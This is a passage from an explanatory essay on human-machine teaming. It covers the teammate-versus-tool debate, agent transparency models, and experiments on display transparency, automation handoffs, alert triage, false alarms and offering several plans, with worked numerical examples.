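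Other critics think machines lack something more basic. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots have neither humanlike mental models nor a sense of self, and that people will therefore distrust them and reject them as teammates. The computer scientist William Clancey thinks true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project, and he would call the machines "assistants". Klein and colleagues sympathise, but keep the language of teamwork because it may help designers prevent surprises like the deleted altitude limits.

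The National Academies argue that team membership depends on what a member does, knows and contributes. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people searched the rubble alongside trained dogs and drones. A dog can be useful to the team without searching as a person would. The committee also rejects the assumption that teammates must have equal abilities, responsibility or authority. It concedes that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates, and treats the criteria as goals for designers.

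This functional sense of "team" is reasonable, but it can cover almost anything. Definitions differ on what the machine must do. The National Academies quote one from Cuevas and colleagues (2007) that requires only people and AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. McNeese and colleagues (2018) want the machine to do the essential work of a human teammate, including teamwork. Wynne and Lyons (2018) measure how far the operator perceives the machine as a partner and not just an instrument. The table applies these three ideas to two set-ups from published experiments.

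| What makes it a team | A guard accepts or rejects a face-recognition match | Two people and an AI take reconnaissance photographs from the air |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs coordination | Barely | Yes |
| The machine does a human teammate's work, including teamwork | No | Only if it communicates and adapts as a crew member would |
| The person perceives a partner | Depends on the guard | Depends on the crew |

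Researchers use the term "human-AI team" for different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 experiments and identifies five main types of team. In 18 of the experiments, the person's role included accepting or rejecting a recommendation from the machine, which is close to ordinary human-in-the-loop approval. Hughes and Habli doubt that results from one type apply to another. They trace part of the confusion about what counts as a team to the definitions researchers use. The commonly cited paper by O'Neill and colleagues (2022) takes its idea of a team indirectly from the psychology of human teams, and few later papers go back to that psychology.

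Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, put more weight on the person's reaction. A pilot sets an autopilot's heading much as he would choose a floor in a lift, even though his life depends on the autopilot. He would probably recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his trusted wingman. Lyons and colleagues think close cooperation with the drone draws on social habits that people evolved for hunting and fighting in groups.

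Lyons and colleagues may be right about the psychology, but a pilot's feelings are a poor test of whether a machine is a good team member. A friendly voice could make an unreliable drone seem like a partner. Lyons and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chien and colleagues (2020) in which people were twice as likely to comply with a route planner when they could see why it recommended redirecting a drone. Those participants had better information, which can explain the result without a social bond.

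### A person behind the interface

A thought experiment helps separate the interface from whatever is behind it. Suppose an airline secretly replaces the flight computer with an experienced pilot in another room. Like the computer, she receives only sensor readings and the captain's typed entries, and can only move the controls and fill in the same fields on the display.

The captain enters altitude limits and then changes the runway. The hidden pilot realises that the limits still apply and keeps them, so the landing goes better than it did for most of Sarter and Woods's pilots. But are the two a team?

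She is hardly a team member. If she is unsure about one of the limits, she can't ask. If ice builds up on a wing, she can't warn the captain that she is running out of control authority. He doesn't know she exists, so he has made no agreement with her and can't adjust his flying to help her. She has the mental models and sense of self that Groom and Nass find missing in robots, but they do the captain little good, because putting more intelligence behind a poor interface will not make a team.

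She might work out a way to signal trouble by rocking the wings, but she would be doing it in spite of the interface.

If the two of them had a voice link and the captain knew who she was, they could become a team within minutes. She would ask about the limits and report the ice, and he would tell her what he planned to do next. If software then replaced her and gave the same questions and warnings at the same moments, the captain and the software would still be a team in the functional sense, because the aircraft would still keep to its limits and the captain would still learn about the ice in time.

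The flight has lost someone who made a commitment and can answer for it. This makes little practical difference in a routine landing, but it could matter a great deal in an unforeseen emergency. The hidden pilot wants the aircraft to land safely and will do whatever that takes, whereas the software's questions and warnings may not cover what is needed. The objection from Groom and Nass is therefore most useful as a prediction about unfamiliar situations, and designers can at least partly test that prediction.

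In "Wizard of Oz" studies, a person secretly plays the part of the AI. Qadri and colleagues cite examples that used flight simulators. Such studies are a good way to test whether an interface allows teamwork, but they are much weaker evidence that a machine could do the hidden person's job, because that person draws on a lifetime of common ground with other people.

### Teammate or tool

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, argues that the teammate metaphor misleads designers and that they would do better to build powerful tools under human control, which he calls "supertools" and "tele-bots". The dispute is about as old as interactive computing. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted the computer to be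 a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 wanted it to augment people's abilities.

Shneiderman thinks the teammate metaphor tempts designers to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. One group built a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages describing what its camera "saw", although a photograph would have been faster and more detailed. He prefers the Da Vinci surgical robot, which surgeons control from a console, and NASA's Mars rovers, which avoid obstacles by themselves but have dozens of operators on Earth.

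The rescue robot is a good example of bad design, but the four premises do not require a machine to talk like a person. Klein and colleagues likewise compare needless imitation of human teams to putting flapping wings on an aeroplane because birds have them. Observability and directability are also what a surgeon wants from a tool, so the two camps would often build the same thing.

They differ on machines that take the initiative or refuse an instruction. A remote agent does not control a driverless taxi that rejects her suggestion in the way a driver controls a bulldozer. Calling the taxi a tool doesn't help decide when it should reject a suggestion or how it should tell her.

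Shneiderman's worry that the metaphor creates false expectations has better support. The developers of the office agent instructed it to be friendly, partly so that people would treat it as a teammate. Qadri and colleagues report that one user trusted it more because it showed personality, while another never wanted it to act human or offer praise. A friendly manner is not evidence that a machine is reliable, so trust gained that way could be dangerous in a cockpit.

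Shneiderman's other objection is that computers are never legally or morally accountable, which he expects to remain true. Supporters of teaming mostly agree. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review that treats AI agents as potential team members, accepts that they can't be entirely responsible for decisions and adds that this can complicate trust within the team. MITRE's guide also keeps people accountable. An article in Communications of the ACM defends the word "co-pilot" on similar grounds, because the pilot assigns the co-pilot's duties and has ultimate responsibility for the flight. The comparison is imperfect because software faces no penalty comparable to a human co-pilot losing their licence.

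Calling a machine a teammate may not reduce the responsibility people assign to its operator. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants assigned more responsibility to a person whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human, by about 11 points on the study's scale. They also attributed less of a mind to the AI, but this did not account for the difference. One experiment on people's judgements can't settle how a court or an employer would divide the blame, but it suggests that operators have at least as much reason to fear being blamed for a machine's mistakes as the public has to fear that nobody will be.

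Some researchers want to stop choosing between calling a machine a tool and calling it a teammate. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead. Qadri and colleagues think that calling an agent a tool ignores how much initiative newer agents take, while calling it a teammate makes it harder to see who is accountable. They would treat an agent as a new kind of non-human actor in an organisation, with a named chain of people responsible for what it does.

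That last proposal is worth adopting whatever the machine is called. But a named person can still lack the information or the time to control the machine, like the drone operator whose veto came too late.

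## Transparency: showing what the machine is doing and what it will do next

An operator who is responsible for a machine needs to know what it is doing. Supporters of human-machine teaming define transparency as the operator's access to the machine's state, reasoning and intentions, and they divide it into observability and predictability.

For a search drone, observability means the operator knows its current task and the reason for it, how much of the area it has searched, its battery level, and anything that makes the job harder, such as glare off the water. Predictability means the operator knows what the drone will do next and what would change that. For example, the operator might know that the drone will turn north at the bridge, but will fly home instead if its battery falls below 25 percent.

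A machine can be predictable without being observable, or the reverse. If a drone flies a fixed grid beyond radio range, its operator can work out where it will be in ten minutes, but she can't tell if its camera has failed. If another drone continuously streams its position and video but chooses its route with a planner she doesn't understand, she can watch what it does but will still be surprised every few minutes by where it goes next.

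Cleland-Huang and colleagues define these terms a little differently. They count the machine's future intentions as part of observability, and they include in predictability how and in what circumstances the machine's reliability changes. Reliability is easy to forget. An operator may know exactly where a drone will fly but not know that its vision software does worse over choppy water.

Researchers also disagree about whether transparency is a property of the display or of the person. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes it as the operator's awareness of the machine's behaviour, reliability and intention. The US Army researcher Jessie Chen and her colleagues, quoted in slides at the National Academies, define it as the quality of an interface that lets the operator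 comprehend the machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The difference matters for experiments because researchers can easily add a panel to a display, but they have to measure whether anyone understood it.

### Explanations and raw data

Transparency differs from explainability, which is an account of how an output arose, though people often confuse the two. Verhagen's Delft doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), treats transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. For example, a drone's display that reads "possible person, reliability low" discloses information. Adding that fog makes the picture unlike the software's training images would clarify why the reliability is low.

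A detailed explanation can be valuable long after the event. The NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash explains the software's errors almost second by second. During the event, a much cruder signal could have helped the operator, such as a tone that sounded while the software kept relabelling an object ahead. The tone would have given her about four seconds to look up, which is too short to read an account of discarded tracking histories.

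More data doesn't necessarily make a display more transparent either. If Uber had put every label, radar return and planned path on the tablet, the operator would have had more to read and no better idea of when to brake. Sarter and Woods's pilots missed two indications that vanished from a display, and a fuller display would probably have made the change harder to notice. A transparent display lets the operator find the answer she needs in the time she has. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, describe interface design as a balance between supporting effective understanding and avoiding too much distracting information.

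Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that a static snapshot of a machine's state can also go out of date within seconds, while the person is still interpreting it. They want displays that update continuously and keep a history, so that the person can look back to see why a drone did something.

### A three-level model of the display

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the model of the same name (SAT), an influential guide to what a display should contain. The "agent" is the autonomous machine or its software. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. It also uses the idea from trust research that people judge automation by its purpose, process and performance, and the practice in artificial intelligence of describing an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions.

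Bhaskara sets out what belongs at each level. As an on-screen example, suppose a drone searching a river from 30 metres up meets mist and descends to 22 metres.

| Level | What the display shows | What the drone's operator would read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals, status, and current or proposed actions | Searching section 4. Descending from 30 m to 22 m. |
| 2 | Reasoning, including constraints and trade-offs | Mist. Camera cannot reliably pick out a person from above 22 m. |
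| 3 | Projected outcome, its likelihood and the uncertainty | Section 4 will take 16 more minutes, up from 12. Battery allows 18. Mist may thicken. |

The projection is based on the width of river that the camera covers, which is proportional to altitude. At the same speed, the remaining search therefore takes 12 × 30 ÷ 22, or about 16 minutes. If the mist forced the drone down to 19 metres, the search would take 12 × 30 ÷ 19, or about 19 minutes, and the battery would run out first. The operator might therefore want to send a second drone now. She could work this out from level 1 if she knew the formula and had time.

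The numbering can be misleading because Endsley's levels describe the operator's awareness, while Chen and colleagues' levels describe the information on the screen. An operator who is busy with another drone can fail to reach any of Endsley's levels even when the display provides all three of Chen's.

Observability draws on levels 1 and 2, while predictability draws on level 1 for the machine's next action and on level 3 for the result. The model has no obvious place for the conditions under which the machine would change its plan, so a designer has to add them. In this example, the most useful addition might be the battery level at which the drone will abandon the search.

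Chen and colleagues suggested that when there is little time, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, not all three levels. This seems sensible for a drone about to land on a roof, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that the suggestion was still untested.

### What the machine believes about its operator

Joseph Lyons proposed a broader model in 2013, which Bhaskara also describes. One half, "robot-to-human" transparency, largely overlaps with Chen's levels. It covers what the robot is for, what task it is doing, how it reaches decisions and how it senses its surroundings. Lyons gives an example of why an operator might care how a robot reaches decisions. An operator who knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors will know to distrust it when somebody has tampered with the sensors.

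The machine should also show what it has inferred about the operator, which is called "robot-of-human" transparency. This includes which tasks it treats as hers and whether she seems tired or overloaded. For example, drone software that tracks response times could display "Operator busy: three alerts unanswered. Holding minor alerts until 14:40."

That line is useful because the machine's estimate of her workload may be wrong. She may have seen all three alerts and decided that none needed an answer, and she can then correct the machine with a button. If the software held back alerts without showing the line, she could not tell whether the mission was quiet or the machine had wrongly classed her as busy. Any machine that adapts to a model of its operator can surprise her in this way, so showing her the model becomes more important as the machine uses it more.

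Holder and colleagues use "bi-directional transparency" more broadly, to include the machine's ability to obtain and interpret the information it needs about the person. A camera that detects an operator's fatigue gives the machine this ability even if the operator never learns what it detected, whereas Lyons's model would require the machine to show the operator the result. Holder and colleagues note that researchers have studied the flow of information from people to machines much less than the reverse.

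### Two displays in Drone Response

Drone Response, Cleland-Huang and colleagues' system for emergency missions, has working examples of both a status display and an explanation.

The status display shows what several drones are doing in a single diagram. Each drone carries a state machine, which lists the tasks it can perform and the events that move it from one task to another. A program on the ground collects the states and transitions from every active drone and merges them into the diagram. It marks each drone's current task with a coloured token, which moves when the drone changes task. In one example, the green drone is on standby, the red and orange ones are searching, the purple one is carrying out surveillance and the blue one has detected a victim.

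This way, a responder can take in five drones at a glance, which she could hardly do with five video feeds. The diagram also makes the drones a little more predictable, since the arrows leaving a task show what might follow it. But it doesn't show which arrow a drone will take, or when. And because the program merges the transitions of all the drones, an arrow out of "searching" may be available to the red drone but not the orange one.

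The explanations come from templates. Whenever a drone changes its behaviour, it sends three snippets of text to the ground, describing what prompted the change, what the drone did and why. Software there uses them to fill in one of four templates, chosen according to whether the event was outside or inside the drone and whether the machine or a person initiated the change. For the drone in the mist, the message would be that the blue drone had encountered misty weather and had descended by 8 metres because of limited visibility.

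This takes little time or effort to read. In Chen's terms, though, the message contains levels 1 and 2 and omits level 3. The responder learns about the 8 metres and the mist, but not that the search will now take a third longer. The method can also explain a change only if somebody wrote the snippets for it in advance. When the rationale is "high confidence in victim sighting", the message gives the vision software's score without explaining what in the picture produced it.

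Cleland-Huang and colleagues offer these displays as worked examples. Whether displays of this kind help anyone is a question for experiments.

### Experiments on how much to show

Bhaskara reviewed five early studies that varied how much a machine disclosed, and their results were mixed. All five started with a bare plan or basic status and then added layers of information, and three followed Chen's model.

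The most encouraging results came from Mercado and colleagues (2016). Participants directed unmanned vehicles on missions, and an agent recommended Plan A over Plan B for each one. Some participants' displays showed only the plan. Others also showed the agent's reasoning, such as how fast each vehicle was and how well it suited the job. The fullest version added statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The figures for the plan alone are calculated from the increases that Bhaskara reports.

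| Display | Accepted the agent's plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76 | 55 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87 | 67 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89 | 81 |

The right-hand column matters more for safety. With the plan alone, people followed 45 of every 100 bad recommendations, only slightly better than chance. Adding the reasoning cut this to 33, and adding the uncertainty cut it to 19. Showing uncertainty barely improved decisions when the agent was right, which makes sense because its purpose is to make people doubt the advice. The extra information did not slow people down or increase the workload they reported.

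Wright and colleagues (2016) found a limit to the benefit of giving people more information about an agent's recommendations. Their participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while answering radio messages and looking out for threats, and an agent sometimes recommended a change of route. In the plainest version, the agent gave only the recommendation. The middle version added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the fullest also added the time of the report, for example one hour ago. Participants who saw the reason without the time followed the fewest bad recommendations. With the time added, most of that benefit disappeared, and the difference from the plainest version was no longer statistically significant.

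The time of the fog report was relevant, because an hour-old report may well be out of date. But participants had to work out what the time implied, and Wright and colleagues thought it created ambiguity. Mercado's display showed explicitly what information the agent lacked. This difference may explain why extra information helped in one study and hurt in the other, though the tasks differed in other ways too. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines whether the amount of information influences complacency of the kind the NTSB described at Tempe.

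In the convoy experiment, the people who made the fewest such mistakes also gave their display the lowest usability ratings, and they trusted the agent less than the people who had the fullest version. A design team that chose the display users liked most would have rejected the one that produced the fewest mistakes.

Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) had people monitor a simulated robot that accompanied an infantry squad past obstacles, and paused the simulation to ask them questions about the robot. The first of four displays showed the robot's basic status, and each of the others added one more kind of information, first its reasons, then its predicted use of resources, then its uncertainty about those predictions. People who saw predictions understood the robot's reasoning better than those who saw only status and reasons, and were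 better at projecting what would happen. Adding uncertainty produced no reliable advantage over any other display. Bhaskara treats this as evidence that too much information can overwhelm people, which may be right, but the fullest display wasn't reliably worse than the others either.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the model, later wrote that performance consistently improved across their studies as agents became more transparent. The convoy experiment doesn't fit that claim, and in an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues (2015), people planning a route used more fuel when the display added predictions to the agent's reasoning. Overall, giving the machine's reasons usually helped, while adding further layers sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes did harm, and nobody had a good explanation for why. The three studies that measured workload found that transparency had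 no effect on it.

### Twenty-four Army aviators

Even so, the main concern about transparency is that a display that improves comprehension may also add to workload, because it is one more panel to scan. Vogl and colleagues cite a systematic review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, among other work, for this concern, and their own experiment, which the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reported in November 2025, appears to confirm it.

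Twenty-four qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, did four jobs at once on a desktop computer. They put out warning lights within five seconds, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and kept two leaking fuel tanks near a set level. Automation could take over any of the jobs, and it performed each one about as well as a novice. The software estimated the aviator's workload from the jobs in progress. It moved to automate a job when the estimate rose above an upper threshold, and to hand one back when the estimate fell below a lower threshold.

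Vogl and colleagues varied the transparency of the display and whether handoffs between the aviator and the automation were voluntary or forced. The opaque display had only a row of switches that showed which tasks the automation was doing. The transparent display added a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust some settings. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the software made the transfer and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it. Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations.

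The researchers grouped their measures into workload, situation awareness and trust, and tested each group as a whole. They concluded that transparent displays raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35). If the display had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about two of every thousand such experiments. The display accounted for about a third of the relevant variation. They found that the type of handoff affected trust (p = .002, η² = .34), which was higher with voluntary handoffs, and that the display had no significant effect on it (p = .098). Both factors affected situation awareness, the handoff (η² = .58) more strongly than the display (η² = .29). The researchers judged opaque displays with voluntary handoffs the best combination overall and transparent displays with forced handoffs the worst. They recommended opaque displays as the default for Army cockpits.

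The averages Vogl and colleagues publish are hard to reconcile with part of this. They reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. The table below uses the original signs, so higher is better in every row except the first and the last.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
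| Workload as aviators rated it (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Percentage of time looking at the fuel job while it was automated | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

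The aviators' own ratings of workload barely differed between the displays. Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score. Vogl and colleagues describe both as worse with the transparent display, but by their own scoring rule both averages are better with that display. They also report stronger projection with the opaque display, although the average was more than twice as high with the transparent one. The comprehension scores do fit their account, averaging 0.78 with opaque displays and 0.70 with transparent ones. Aviators also looked back at the joystick and fuel tasks more often with the opaque display, which the researchers count as a sign of better awareness.

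A test on a group of measures can show that two displays differ without showing which is better, so the researchers had to take the direction from the separate measures. Someone may have read a reversed score as an ordinary one at that stage, or the mistake may be in the table. Until the laboratory clears this up, the study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload and not a good reason for a designer to remove a panel.

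The results on handoffs look sounder. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when the aviators controlled the transfers and 0.64 when the software did, and the radio scores were 69 and 44 respectively. One comprehension question was about which jobs the automation had done in the previous round. People who make the transfers themselves are likely to remember, which fits Endsley and Kiris's idea that active decisions keep an operator aware.

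Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between voluntary and forced handoffs. After correction for multiple tests, the only single measure that differed significantly was the share of time aviators spent looking at the fuel job while the automation was running it, about 13 percent under voluntary handoffs and 26 percent under forced ones. Vogl and colleagues count less looking as more trust, but this automation made mistakes about a fifth of the time, and an operator who stops watching such a system may be complacent. Aviators under forced handoffs also had reason to keep looking, because the job could come back to them without warning.

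The experiment had only twenty-four participants, ten minutes is a short time in which to form trust, and a desktop task battery lacks the motion, stress and stakes of flight, as Vogl and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested a single version of the panel. It showed the machine's estimate of the operator's workload, which Lyons classes as transparency about the human, but little about how the automation was doing the four jobs. The panel also let the operator change settings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of control. The "opaque" display still showed who was doing what, which is a fair part of observability, so the experiment compared basic status information with the same information plus the panel.

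### Does it have to be on the screen?

Vogl and colleagues suggest making transparency information available on demand, or showing it during training and quieter phases of flight. The idea is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it, because the panel was either present for the full ten minutes or absent. The suggestion points to a useful distinction between an operator's need for information and her need to see it all the time.

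There is fairly good evidence that people need to see a machine's reasons, uncertainty and predictions. Mercado's participants caught far more bad advice when they had the agent's reasons and uncertainty, and Selkowitz's participants understood the robot better when they could see its predictions. These studies do not show that the information must stay on the screen. In the convoy and mission-planning experiments, the reasons came with a recommendation, when the person had a decision to make.

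Some transparency doesn't need a screen. Holder and colleagues discuss "displaced transparency", in which people learn about a machine from its visible behaviour or from communication at other times. An operator who has watched a drone fail in fog during training already knows much of what a level 2 display would show. Holder and colleagues recommend training people with real data from their own site and letting them see the system fail before they depend on it. In their experience, the manufacturer's trainers often use data that shows the product at its best instead.

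Recent work supports fitting the information to the job. Verhagen's simulation studies found that the effects of transparency and explanations depend on how much the person and machine rely on each other. In morally sensitive situations, participants took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. Verhagen also designed a firefighting robot that proposes its next destination, explains the choice and then drives there by itself. This spares firefighters most of the steering, which is hard to do by camera when visibility is poor. Verhagen reports that the design needs further refinement and that training matters.

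In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collision and grounding. The navigators' task was to interpret the display, whereas the Army aviators had to use the panel alongside four other jobs. Designers need both kinds of test, because people may understand a display when they study it but be unable to use it when they also have to answer a radio call.

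Information on demand only helps if the operator knows when to ask for it. The pilots Sarter and Woods describe believed their altitude limits were still in force, so they had no reason to open a menu and check whether the computer had deleted them. Operators can't rely on the machine to provide the information unasked either. Holder and colleagues observe that machines are still worse than people at recognising when someone needs information she hasn't requested.

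A machine should announce a change that undoes something the operator is relying on, even if she is busy. It can usually hold back the reasons until she wants them. It should show any uncertainty about a recommendation beside the recommendation, because an operator with no reason to doubt the advice won't look for the uncertainty.

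## Augmented cognition: directing attention and comparing options

An operator who can see everything a machine is doing may still overlook an important reading or settle on the first plan that seems workable. Augmented cognition, the framework's second heading, is the machine's support for the operator's thinking. It covers directing her attention, exploring possible solutions with her, and adapting when circumstances change.

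Augmented cognition also has an older, narrower sense, in which the support depends on sensing the operator's mental state, for example from her eye movements or brain activity. Cleland-Huang and colleagues list eye-trackers and brain interfaces as possible sources of data about the person, alongside ordinary screens and radio controllers. But a battery warning or a planner that offers two routes can support her thinking without sensing her mental state, and both are augmented cognition in the broad sense.

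### What an alert has to do

McDermott and colleagues require alerts to arrive early enough, and with enough information, for the operator to intervene effectively. One of their examples is Auto-GCAS, a system that automatically pulls up an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move closer together as the danger grows, and the automatic pull-up begins when they touch. The pilot can judge from the gap how much time he has left, which he couldn't do from a single warning tone.

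A good alert also gives the consequence of a change. In an example from McDermott and colleagues, a driverless ground vehicle reports that a missing bridge will make it late at its target, so its operator does not have to find the detour and work out the delay herself. They also want the machine to state what its calculations left out. For example, a cockpit assistant might recommend a flight path and add that it did not consider the wind, so the pilot knows what to check.

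Designers must also decide when an assistant should interrupt. McDermott and colleagues describe one that supports an operator during a life-critical procedure. It alerts her immediately if she skips a critical step, but if new sensor data arrives, it waits two minutes until she has finished. This requires a model of her work and a measure of each message's urgency. Either can be wrong, so it would be sensible to limit how long the assistant can hold back any message.

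### Triage in Drone Response

A mission with several drones can produce more alerts than anyone can read. Cleland-Huang and colleagues' Drone Response uses rules to select which ones to display. It always displays the alerts that the rules mark as essential. The others have a priority from 1 to 5 and appear only if the total stays within a set limit. The software selects alerts separately for each open screen, so the map and another view can show different ones. The people who commission the system supply the initial rules, and both the responders and the software can change them during a mission.

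Suppose the map can show at most six alerts and already shows two essential ones, for a failing motor and a lost radio link. If seven lesser alerts arrive, the map shows the four with the highest priority and hides the other three. Another essential alert would then replace the least important of those four.

The scheme works only if designers are strict about what counts as essential. If they mark ten alerts as essential, all ten appear whatever the limit, and everyone who contributes to the design will have some reason to want their own alert on the list. Priorities can also change during a mission. A battery may deserve a low priority at 40 percent charge and a high one at 20 percent, which is a good reason to let the rules change too. A small counter on the map could show the responder how many more alerts are hidden.

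Triage selects which alerts the responder sees, but it has no effect on how many of them are true.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose software checks a drone fleet's motors 1,000 times, and a real fault is present during 10 of those checks. The designers can choose a sensitive setting or a strict one.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that trigger an alert | 95% | 80% |
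| Healthy checks that trigger an alert | 5% | 1% |
| True alerts | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 10 × 0.80 = 8 |
| False alerts | 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 | 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9.5 ÷ 59 = 16% | 8 ÷ 17.9 = 45% |
| Faults missed | 0.5 | 2 |

At the sensitive setting, five of every six alerts are false. Healthy checks outnumber faults by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the healthy checks produces far more false alerts than true ones. A test with 500 faults and 500 healthy checks would hide this problem, because 95 percent of its alerts would be real. Buyers of such a detector should therefore ask how common faults were in the test.

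If the operator takes 17 seconds to deal with each alert, the sensitive setting takes up about 17 minutes of her time, 14 of them on false alarms. The strict setting takes up about 5 minutes but misses two faults, while the sensitive one would probably miss one at most. If a motor fault could bring a drone down on a crowd, the sensitive setting may be worth the 14 minutes spent on false alarms.

The two columns are close to what a single detector would produce at two different thresholds. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the designers need more evidence. For example, the software could take a second reading and alert only if both show a fault. At the sensitive setting, this would give 9 true alerts and 2.5 false ones and miss 1 fault, so 78 percent of alerts would be real. These figures hold only if the two readings go wrong independently,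 which they wouldn't if a loose sensor caused both errors. The second reading also takes time.

Designers can also use both thresholds at once. The software could sound a tone for the 18 or so alerts that pass the strict threshold and silently mark the other 41 on the map. Nearly half the tones would indicate real faults, and the operator could check the silent marks for the remaining one or two when she has time.

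### How people respond to false alarms and misses

People can depend on an alert system in two ways: compliance, which means acting on its alerts, and reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should damage only compliance, and misses only reliance. For example, if a detector often raises false alarms but never misses a fault, the operator has good reason to doubt its alerts but can still trust that there is no fault when it is silent.

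*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge and pressing a key when its value left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed with each 30-second trial. A failure occurred in half of the trials.

One group of students had no help with the gauge, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures in the 80 main trials but also sounded 32 times when nothing was wrong. The fourth group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two faulty alerts were therefore each right in 60 percent of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

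| | No alert | Perfect alert | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a failure (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| The same, when the alert had sounded correctly | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The last row gives d′, a standard measure that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the two cases apart. Students whose alert was prone to false alarms took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no alert, and they were worse at recognising one. They apparently checked the gauge before believing the alert, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Students whose alert was prone to misses did about as well as those with no alert. On the rare occasions when it sounded, they responded as quickly as students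 with a perfect alert.

The results contradicted the theory's prediction about reliance. While the alert was silent, students in the false-alarm group could safely have ignored the gauge, but they did worse with the joystick than the group with the perfect alert, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. They also suggest that the students may have checked the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster, or that the extra interruptions disrupted their work.

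Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found some earlier evidence for this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which recorded where pilots looked during simulated drone missions. They reported that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. That holds for their task, but it would be unwise to apply it to every detector. Each group had about eight students, and missing a failure could cost them at most part of a bonus, whereas a real operator would have much more to lose by ignoring an alert. Failures were also far more common than in most real systems, so 56 percent of the alerts in the false-alarm group were real, compared with 16 percent in the motor example. A real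 operator would therefore have more reason to doubt an alert.

The experiment shows that false alarms slow the response to true alerts and disrupt other work, besides taking time to dismiss. A designer who counts only the time spent dismissing them will set the alert threshold too low. McDermott and colleagues require designers to minimise false alarms, but a detector that never sounds would meet that requirement, so it needs to be paired with a limit on missed detections.

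### Several plans instead of one

After an alert, the operator often has to choose what to do next. McDermott and colleagues want the machine to quickly generate several plans that are "operationally distinct". Suppose a drone's planner offers three search routes along a river that differ only in where the drone turns round. These are effectively one plan, because all three will fail if the current has already carried the victim over a weir.

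A more useful set of options might be to search upstream with one drone, send two drones along opposite banks, or keep one drone at the weir while another searches. The responder can choose between these using information the planner doesn't have, such as how well the victim swims.

With a what-if test, she changes an assumption and sees how each plan would turn out. If the boat leaves ten minutes late, the plan with a drone at the weir may become the best one. She then knows that her choice depends on when the boat leaves, and that she should ask the crew.

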